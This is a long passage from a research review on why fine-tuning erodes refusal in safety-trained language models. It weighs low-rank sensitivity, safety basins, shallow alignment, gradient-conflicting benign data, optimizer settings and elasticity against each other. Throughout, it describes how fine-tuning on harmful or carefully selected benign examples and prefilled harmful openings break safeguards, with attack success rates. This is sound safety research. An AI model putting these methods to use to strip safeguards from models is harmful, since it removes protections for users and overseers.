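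They argue that defences of this kind fail because the sensitive subspace itself rotates as the model changes. That is possible, but rotation is a separate mechanism from the bending of the path, which their main theorems analyse with a fixed subspace. When they allow for rotation in an appendix, the lower bound is reduced by another term that grows as $t^2$, so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. A good test would be to block movement along the most sensitive directions throughout fine-tuning and see whether refusal survives. If refusal survived, that would support the overwriting claim for directions, even though the corresponding freeze on individual weights failed.

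### What Springer and colleagues measured

In their first experiment, they looked for low-rank sensitivity. They calculated gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection, and estimated $F$ separately for each weight matrix. For every type of matrix, a few eigenvalues of $F$ were much larger than the rest.

Some of this concentration is automatic, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100. The steep decline among those 100 eigenvalues is more informative, but it depends on the empirical Fisher, which uses given replies instead of replies sampled from the model. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) warns that this can approximate the true Fisher poorly. Sensitivity can also be concentrated without being high. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowers the largest eigenvalues for safety by a factor of roughly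 a hundred.

The second experiment tested whether fine-tuning moves a model further into the sensitive directions when the data are more damaging. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix:

$$\text{OS}=v^\top F\,v$$

Here $v$ is the compressed weight change, so the score is twice the loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Gemini-2.5-Flash then graded replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

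| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
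| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful examples, while the first three datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples raised the harm grade to about 3.7 in both models, but their overlap scores did not stand out clearly from those of the benign data. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca data could explain this.

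Although this is only one failure in seven, it matters because the theory is supposed to explain how harmless examples break safety. Among the datasets grouped as risky, only the selected Alpaca examples have harmless content (bad medical advice, for instance, does not), and the score missed them. The mathematics problems are also a difficult case, since they raised Qwen's harm grade to 3.42 with full fine-tuning despite belonging to the low-overlap group.

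With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relationship. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make sensitivities measured before training less relevant. After two of the LoRA runs on Llama, the harm grade was 1.10, essentially the same as without fine-tuning. This is further evidence that degradation isn't inevitable for every task.

The overlap score has two other weaknesses. It uses the weight changes measured after training, so a developer can't compute it beforehand, although Springer and colleagues present it as a tool for assessing risk in advance. It also grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that changes the model more gets a higher score even if its update favours no particular directions. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would separate the effect of the update's size from that of its direction.

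Neither experiment tests the steering mechanism. Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, which they describe as computationally prohibitive, and they did not check whether damage grows as $t^4$ over training time. The coupling may be easier to estimate than they suggest. The vector $\nabla g\,g$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction, so comparing the gradients at two nearby points along that direction approximates it without computing the whole matrix $\nabla g$.

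### Safety basins

Researchers can test the random-update calculation directly by adding random noise to a model's weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models. Each model kept refusing harmful requests as the noise grew, until refusal collapsed almost all at once. The paper calls the region where a model stays safe a "safety basin".

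The flat floor and steep edge are consistent with the smooth quadratic formula, because the formula describes the probability of safe replies, which can fall steadily while the model's most likely reply is still a refusal. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Huanran Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that basins appear mainly when researchers score generated answers as right or wrong, and that measures based on likelihood change smoothly. They also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas Peng and colleagues thought the shape was unique to safety.

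Peng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning breaks safety by dragging the model out of its basin. They saved Llama-2 after each pass over 100 harmful examples and plotted these versions along the line from the original model to the final one. But this line starts at a safe model and ends at an unsafe one, so safety must fail somewhere along it. They chose this line because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path of training and would not show that path. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the basin in a different direction from the random ones, and a basin that is wide in random directions may offer little protection against it. Llama-2 had a better average safety margin under random noise than Vicuna (85.3 vs. 73.3), yet fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate to 85.2%, close to Vicuna's 89.2%.

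Huanran Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rescaling different updates to the same length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the developer's own further training was about as safe as a random one. The direction of training on Alpaca had a narrower safe range. Along the direction of training on harmful examples, the model lost safety very quickly but kept its mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning updates damage safety much more than random updates of equal length. It doesn't show whether the first gradient or later curvature causes the difference.

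Their theoretical guarantee also illustrates the gap between random and aimed updates. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of the Qwen model moves it a distance of about 250, and it still behaves safely on at least 90% of harmful requests. Given this result, their theorem guarantees that a noised version of the model will behave safely on more than 50% of these requests after any update shorter than about 0.004, however well aimed. The true limit may be larger, since this is only a lower bound.

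### Whether the alignment direction is the safe one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, propose that the safe region is narrow in some directions and wide in others. They define the alignment direction as the weights of the chat model minus those of its base model, the same difference that Safe LoRA uses. They measure how far a model can move along this direction before it becomes unsafe, and compare that with how far it can move along a direction obtained by training on harmful data.

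| Model | Tolerated movement, alignment direction | Tolerated movement, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues also found that the harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. They conclude that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is the dangerous kind. Their defence, AsFT, adds a term to the training objective that penalises this part of the update. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 news-classification examples, 10% of them harmful, the penalty lowered the share of harmful replies from 17.6% to 4.0%, with an accuracy of 84.3%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.6%, with an accuracy of 81.2%.

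The defence works well in these tests, but the geometric explanation doesn't follow. In a space with billions of dimensions, random directions are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction too, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate a lot of random movement. So orthogonality to the alignment direction can't be what makes an update harmful. Yang and colleagues report that random directions are less orthogonal than harmful ones, but the cosine they give for random directions, about 0.008, is roughly 900 times the value that Peng and colleagues' formula gives for a model with seven billion weights. Yang and colleagues may have calculated their cosines over smaller parts of the model.

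Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, and this did not reduce harm. We would expect the same result if the alignment direction had no special role. With a cosine of 0.0006, less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along that direction, so penalising that part changes almost nothing, while penalising the rest shrinks nearly the whole update. AsFT applies its projection matrix by matrix, so the proportions in practice may differ. When Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested a version of Safe LoRA, shrinking the update was enough to restore much of the refusal. Yang and colleagues did not compare their penalty with an ordinary penalty on the size of the update.

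Their results also seem to conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that the strongest directions of the alignment update carried more harm than random ones. Both could be right, because an update can share many directions with the alignment update within each matrix and still be nearly perpendicular to it overall.

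## Rival explanations of why fine-tuning breaks refusal

If safety depends on a few sensitive directions, something must still steer fine-tuning towards them, and nobody has measured what does. Other researchers explain the loss of refusal without starting from a small region. Their accounts should predict four facts:

1. Harmless data can be enough to break refusal.
2. Freezing the weights or layers that a search identifies fails once training is strong enough.
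3. Refusal falls faster than general ability.
4. Refusal comes back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with only ten safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, fifty were enough.

The damage that harmless data does depends heavily on the setup. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) and *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples. The table compares their results with two discussed earlier.

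| Study | Model | Measure | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, refusal phrases | Near 0% | 94% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, refusal phrases | 0.2% | 18.7% |
| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average harm grade, 1 to 5 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, judge model | 6.2% | 75.4% |

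The same model lost nearly all refusal in one study and none in another. An account that makes collapse inevitable therefore predicts too much.

### Disconnected routing

On this account, the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but recognising them no longer leads it to refuse. The idea goes back to the GPT-2 experiment by Andrew Lee and colleagues, in which safety training left the toxic vectors in place and steered the model's activity away from them. Each toxic vector has a matching "key" vector and becomes active when the running vector points in a similar direction to that key. Multiplying seven of these keys by ten raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before safety training, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

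So changing seven vectors undid training that had spread across the whole model. But the researchers chose those vectors deliberately, and ordinary fine-tuning might not find them. They suspect that safety training made small, scattered changes because its objective penalises moving far from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it may work quite differently. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* likewise found that three safety-training methods barely transform the MLP weights, but this finding too is more about how models learn to refuse than how they stop refusing.

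Guo and colleagues applied the routing idea to harmless fine-tuning of modern chat models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised ASR to 60–86% in both the original and the extra-trained models. ASR also rose from 0% to 67% in a Llama model that had learned refusal through direct preference optimization.

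To find out where the damage occurs, they used gradients to estimate the Fisher information of each weight matrix on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and, for comparison, on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. Before the extra safety training, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals. The largest eigenvalue in each matrix made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science. Safety training then flattened the curvature, as described earlier. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, curvature for refusals fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for science.

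Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route near the output, and that high curvature makes this route easy to disrupt. But the curvature was low when fine-tuning began and high only afterwards, so high curvature can't explain why the first steps did so much damage.

The rise may also be a result of lost refusal instead of its cause. Their estimate squares the gradient on given refusals, and that gradient shrinks when the model already expects them. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The squared gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is

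$$(1-p)^2$$

which is 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. The estimate grows 2,500-fold simply because the model refuses less often. The flattening could have the same origin, especially since the 100 harmful prompts came from the safety-training set itself. This doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last one became sharper, so the location of the change may still mean something.

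Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, tests the sharpness explanation more directly. With ASAM, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 examples was 63.3% instead of 75.4% on the original Llama model, and 32.7% instead of 63.6% on Qwen. If sharpness were the main cause on Llama, ASAM should have helped more there. LoRA did prevent the collapse on Llama, but it also limits the update in other ways.

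### What patching the last layer can show

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to look for causal evidence. They measured a refusal margin, which is the score of the strongest refusal word minus that of the strongest compliance word, just before the model begins its reply. They copied the safe model's internal state at one layer into the damaged model. Patching the last layer closed 96.9% of the gap in margin between the two models, and they call this layer the dominant causal locus.

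But we would expect this result wherever the damage arose. The scores for the next word are

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$$

where $h_L$ is the state after the last layer and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into a score for each word. Replacing $h_L$ replaces the result of everything the network has computed so far. If fine-tuning barely changed the normalization and $W_U$, recovery has to be close to 100%, even if all the damage was in layer 3.

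The effect also grew with depth, which is again unsurprising because Guo and colleagues patched only one position in the text. After an early patch, later layers could still bring in damaged information from the rest of the prompt. A better test would restore only the last layer's *weights* and see whether refusal returns. Changes to the last layers aren't necessary to break refusal, at least when fine-tuning on harmful data, since refusal also disappeared in Jungseob Lee and colleagues' control runs, which froze the top of the network.

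Their other evidence is more suggestive. When they converted each layer's state into word scores, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer in the damaged model, but those for compliance words rose earlier and higher, so some preference for refusal evidently remains. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of harmfulness become easier to read as a harmful reply gets longer, so a model can recognize harm and still comply. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning doesn't erase safety, but its reason is nearly the opposite of Guo and colleagues'. It reports that the geometry of the loss on harmful content stays the same.

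Quick recovery is the finding that routing explains most naturally, because reconnecting a surviving mechanism should take less training than building a new one. Guo and colleagues add that starting the reply with a refusal phrase, without retraining, lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must have survived.

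This argument fails because starting a reply with a refusal also reduces harmful replies from models that never had safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made base models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn that from pre-training alone.

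The recovery after training on ten examples needs a similar control, in which a base model trains on the same examples. Guo and colleagues also don't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so some of the recovery could come from the models refusing indiscriminately.

### How much of the damage is general

Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples also reduced the original Llama model's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0, losing almost a third of its margin above the 25 expected from guessing. Some of the lost refusal may be part of this general damage. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0, and at that point it makes little sense to call the damage specific to safety.

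Other results from Guo and colleagues isolate the loss of refusal better. Qwen lost only about 9% of its margin on MMLU, although its refusal also collapsed. LoRA training on 5,000 examples also broke much of Llama's refusal, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score by only three points and slightly improved its reading comprehension. So refusal can fall much faster than utility, although the most dramatic Llama figures exaggerate the difference.

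General damage from fine-tuning can also cause a judge model to mislabel replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, and some then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama-Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In Qwen-3-8B, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, mostly because the model could no longer hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of replies to safety prompts, to catch incoherent text.

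Models trained on Alpaca are less prone to this because Alpaca's answers are ordinary prose. But Guo and colleagues report no measure of coherence, and a model that has lost a third of its margin on MMLU probably writes worse replies.

The choice of test also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. In their LoRA runs, harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then declined, and both 8B models ended up about as safe as they began. It's hard to say whether an account should predict that refusal falls first without knowing when the researchers stopped training and which tests they used.

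### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a model's reply. On harmful prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. If such an opening is enough to make the rest of the reply safe, as it is in base models, training can produce safe replies without changing the later tokens much.

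They checked this by comparing the predictions of chat models and their base models on harmful answers. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later on, so the later text is poorly protected. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most at the same few tokens. Their gradients are the largest because the safe model gives a compliant opening a very low probability. In fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

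If the opening tokens are the weak point, protecting them should protect refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective so that the gradient at token $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the original chat model gives the training token, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model moves away from the old one. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly. Suppose training has made a token 7.4 times as likely as before. With $\beta_t=2$, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is down to 0.04 and learning has nearly stopped. With $\beta_t=0.1$, their value from the sixth token on, it is still 0.90. (The first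 token has an intermediate value of 0.5.)

| Fine-tuning data, Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This constraint worked on harmful data, where freezing half or more of a network's layers did not. It allows any weight to change, so the result suggests that what the model does at the start of a reply matters more than which weights do it. That explains why freezing fails, since many different weights can change the first few tokens, and freezing some of them leaves the others free to do so.

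But the constraint almost holds constant what the test measures. A model that can't change its opening tokens will keep opening with refusals, whatever would otherwise have made it stop. So the experiment shows that the damage requires a change in the opening tokens, but it doesn't explain why a little training changes them so easily.

Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to deepen the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. With five harmful tokens supplied at the start of the reply, ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages had a similar deepening effect, suppressing unsafe text 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100, and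 links this to better resistance when an attacker supplies the opening. Shallow safety training therefore explains the weakness to supplied openings better than the weakness to harmful fine-tuning.

The account fits the other facts fairly well. A few words decide whether a reply is a refusal, whereas an answer to a mathematics problem depends on many, so refusal can fail first. A few examples can also restore those words. On this account, harmless data are enough to break refusal because ordinary answers begin by complying. But then all such data should do damage, and Gemma-7B's attack success rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9% on the three harmless tasks.

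### Conflicting training examples

Perhaps only some harmless examples break refusal. He et al. ranked Alpaca examples by how much more their gradients resembled those of harmful answers than those of safe answers to the same requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from either end of the ranking. A judge model scored the replies, and this method gives lower figures than the phrase check used in the earlier table.

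| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR, judge model |
|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 66.5% |
| Random | 13.0% |
| Bottom of the ranking | 3.8% |

The top examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). Many of them were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Guan and colleagues found similarly damaging examples without comparing them to any harmful text, by selecting those with unusually large gradients. Before they corrected for length, over 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. They explain the damage through shallow alignment, since training on a very short answer mainly changes the opening tokens.

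Guo and colleagues argue against this account. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the examples that each method ranked lowest, which should be the safest. With He and colleagues' method, the attack success rate still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With Guan and colleagues' method, it reached 62% to 71%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

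The counter-test is weaker than it looks because its version of the first ranking, as Guo et al. describe it, compares each example only with harmful answers. He et al. had already tried such a one-sided ranking, and its bottom examples gave a higher ASR (53.1%) than its top examples. The bottom examples became safe only when He et al. added the comparison with safe answers. Guo et al. therefore seem to have reproduced a known failure of the one-sided ranking. The second ranking measures how large a gradient is but not whether it opposes refusal, so its bottom examples may also conflict with refusal.

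By the earlier formula for a single training step, a small step can make refusals less likely only if the gradient of the new data conflicts with the gradient for refusal at that moment. Guo and colleagues broke refusal with randomly chosen examples, which counts against the idea that a few outliers cause all the damage. But those examples must still have conflicted with refusal at some point in training, and we still need to know why.

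Conflict mostly accounts for the differences between harmless datasets, but it doesn't explain why freezing fails or why refusal suffers more than other abilities.

### Optimizer settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training choices for much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps, and allowed extra epochs where learning was slower.

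| Fine-tuning on Dolly | ASR, ordinary settings | ASR, tuned settings | ASR, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

The Llama model's score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 after the tuning. The data also mattered, since training on 15,000 or 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left ASR at 0.2% or less without special settings.

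The last column comes from a method that keeps a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\eta=0.25$, the value that worked best, this average trails the current weights by only a third of a step, which seems far too little to have such an effect. Kim and colleagues also describe the method as drawing on the original model's weights, so it probably keeps the weights closer to their starting values than the formula implies.

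The phrase "largely avoided" is too optimistic for harder tests. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, attacks still succeeded against the tuned Llama model 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings.

Differences in fine-tuning settings could explain some of the disagreement between studies of the same model. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run each experiment once, with one fixed set of parameters. But settings can't explain all of the disagreement in the literature. He et al. and Guo et al. both fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, yet one group saw mild damage and the other saw collapse. Their models, test prompts and judges differed.

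Kim and colleagues connect their results to the safety basin. ASR rose with the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones, and random noise removed refusal at a level where utility was declining only slowly. If refusal tolerates less change to the weights than other abilities do, it should fail first under almost any training. However, a standard penalty on distance from the original weights barely helped. ASR fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and stayed at 18.5% on Alpaca. So distance alone is a poor explanation, unless they set the penalty too low. It also does little to explain why refusal returns after ten examples.

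### Elasticity towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models tend to spring back towards what they learned in pre-training, because pre-training used so much more data. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. Let $D_1$ be the pre-training data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety-training data and $D_3$ a small new dataset. As $D_3$ grows, the model has less capacity for the other two, and

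$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means "in proportion, up to constant factors". If there are 10,000 times as many pre-training data as safety data, performance on the safety data deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast.

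This would explain why almost any new data hurt refusal more than general ability, and why it makes little difference which weights are frozen. But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning uses only the new data, after the rest of training has finished. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

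In its main experiment, "Language Models Resist Alignment" trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. All of these tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they don't show whether harmless data has the same effect.

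Guo and colleagues' results with harmless data mostly go against elasticity. If elasticity were right, models trained on about 10,000 safety examples should have collapsed more than models trained on 256. They collapsed less, with an ASR of 59.6% compared with 85.7% on Llama and 67.5% compared with 72.4% on Qwen. Dataset size also can't be the only factor, because Qwen kept most of what it learned from a small news dataset. Its score on that material rose from 32.1 to 39.4 in training and fell only to 37.9 after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. It lost about a fifth of that gain, a much smaller share than it lost of its refusal.

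Quick recovery is the hardest fact for this account to explain. If models resist safety training and easily revert to their pre-trained behaviour, restoring refusal should take more data than breaking it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it took a tenth as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because safety examples teach refusal directly while Alpaca examples weaken it only as a side effect. Even so, a strong tendency to revert should have been visible.

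On two other benchmarks, fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples returned the Llama model with the most safety training to roughly its level before the extra safety training, which looks like elasticity. The share of StrongReject prompts it handled safely rose from 44.8% to 90.5% with the extra training and fell to 47.0% after fine-tuning. On HEx-PHI, however, the model ended up far less safe than it had been before the extra training, so it didn't simply return to its earlier state.

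### Which accounts leave room for a small region

The table compares what each account predicts.

| Account | Harmless data suffice | Freezing fails | Refusal falls first | Refusal returns quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected routing | Possible, but not explained | Yes, unless the freeze covers the route | Yes | Yes |
| Shallow alignment | Yes, but not why some tasks do no harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
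| Conflicting examples | Yes, and why datasets differ | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Optimizer settings | Yes, under poor settings | No prediction | If refusal tolerates less movement | No prediction |
| Elasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the opposite |

Explanations based on conflicting examples or optimizer settings are compatible with sparse localization, because they concern what moves the weights and how far, not which weights matter for safety. The conflict explanation also offers a reason why harmless training would move safety-critical weights in a harmful direction, which the overwriting claim lacks. But it would apply even if the safety-critical region were large.

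Shallow alignment is also compatible with a small safety-critical region. Wei and colleagues found safety-critical weights almost as well from the opening words of refusals as from full replies, so they may have found the weights that produce those openings. But shallow alignment is a rival to the claim that the region's small size makes refusal fragile. If refusal depends on a few opening words, it would be easy to break even if a billion weights helped produce them.

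The routing explanation may or may not compete with the overwriting claim. It does if the weights that Wei and colleagues identified mainly detect harm, since those weights should then survive fine-tuning. In that case, routing is close to the bypass claim, except that fine-tuning only has to weaken an existing connection and needn't build a new path. Guo and colleagues describe the route as low-rank, so their explanation also relies on a small structure, but it places the weak point near the output instead of in a scattered 3% of weights.

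The clearest rival to the sparsity explanation is elasticity, the hypothesis that fragility depends on the amount of safety data relative to pre-training data. If this is right, two models trained on the same amounts of both should be equally fragile, even if refusal depends on 1% of the weights in one and 30% in the other.

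## What a satisfying mechanistic explanation would have to show

Deleting or freezing the safety-critical region can't show whether its size matters, because neither changes how widely safety is spread across the model's weights. Researchers studying factual knowledge had a related problem, finding that knowing where a model stores a fact was almost no help in choosing where to change it.

### Locating a fact and changing it

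Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, already completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They first added noise to the words naming the subject, which made the correct answer less likely. Then they copied internal states from a run without noise into a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned, which is called the tracing effect. In one example, noise lowered the probability of placing the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about one half.

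Next they edited the same facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, edit success would rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

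A ceiling effect may account for part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They tested only short factual prompts and fairly small models, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of behaviour.

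An edit can change a model's answer at layers other than the one tracing identifies, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 0 to a score, and the model gives the true answer when the total is positive. Tracing would correctly identify the second layer as the source of the answer, but subtracting 6 at any of the three layers would change the answer equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

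Fine-tuning is more like editing a model than tracing its computation, because it can use any change that makes the wanted answers more likely. Knowing where a model computes refusal may therefore be of little help in predicting where fine-tuning will undo it. Jungseob Lee and colleagues' layer-freezing results fit this, because the attack succeeded through layers above the ones that patching had identified.

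The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a behavior's location, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each location they tested and found that edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. So restoring refusal by editing a region is poor evidence that refusal depends on that region, unless edits optimized as thoroughly elsewhere work less well.

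### Which intervention tests which claim

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. On this view, an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different.

Deleting safety-critical weights changes their values, and freezing them prevents fine-tuning from changing them. The claim that safety training is fragile because these weights are few concerns a third variable, their number. To test it, researchers have to vary that number while holding the model's other relevant properties fixed.

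In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver uses mutual manipulability to test whether a part belongs to a mechanism. The part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For refusal, deleting a region of safety-critical weights tests the first condition. Testing the second would require switching the model between refusing and complying, for instance by changing the prompt, and checking that the region's output changes too. A region that meets both conditions is part of how the model refuses, but it may have nothing to do with how fine-tuning stops the model from refusing.

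Redundancy makes it harder to infer what a component does by deleting it, because deleting a component that has a backup may change nothing. Woodward's approach suggests disabling the backup first and then testing the component. The problem is harder with freezing, because the rest of the network keeps learning and may change in ways it wouldn't under ordinary fine-tuning.

Swapping weights after an unrestricted attack avoids this. Researchers would build two hybrids from the original and fine-tuned models and test whether each one refuses harmful requests. The table gives the predictions for a simple case.

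| Region's weights | All other weights | If only the region's changes mattered | If only the other changes mattered | If either set was enough | If both were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original | Complies | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| Original | Fine-tuned | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

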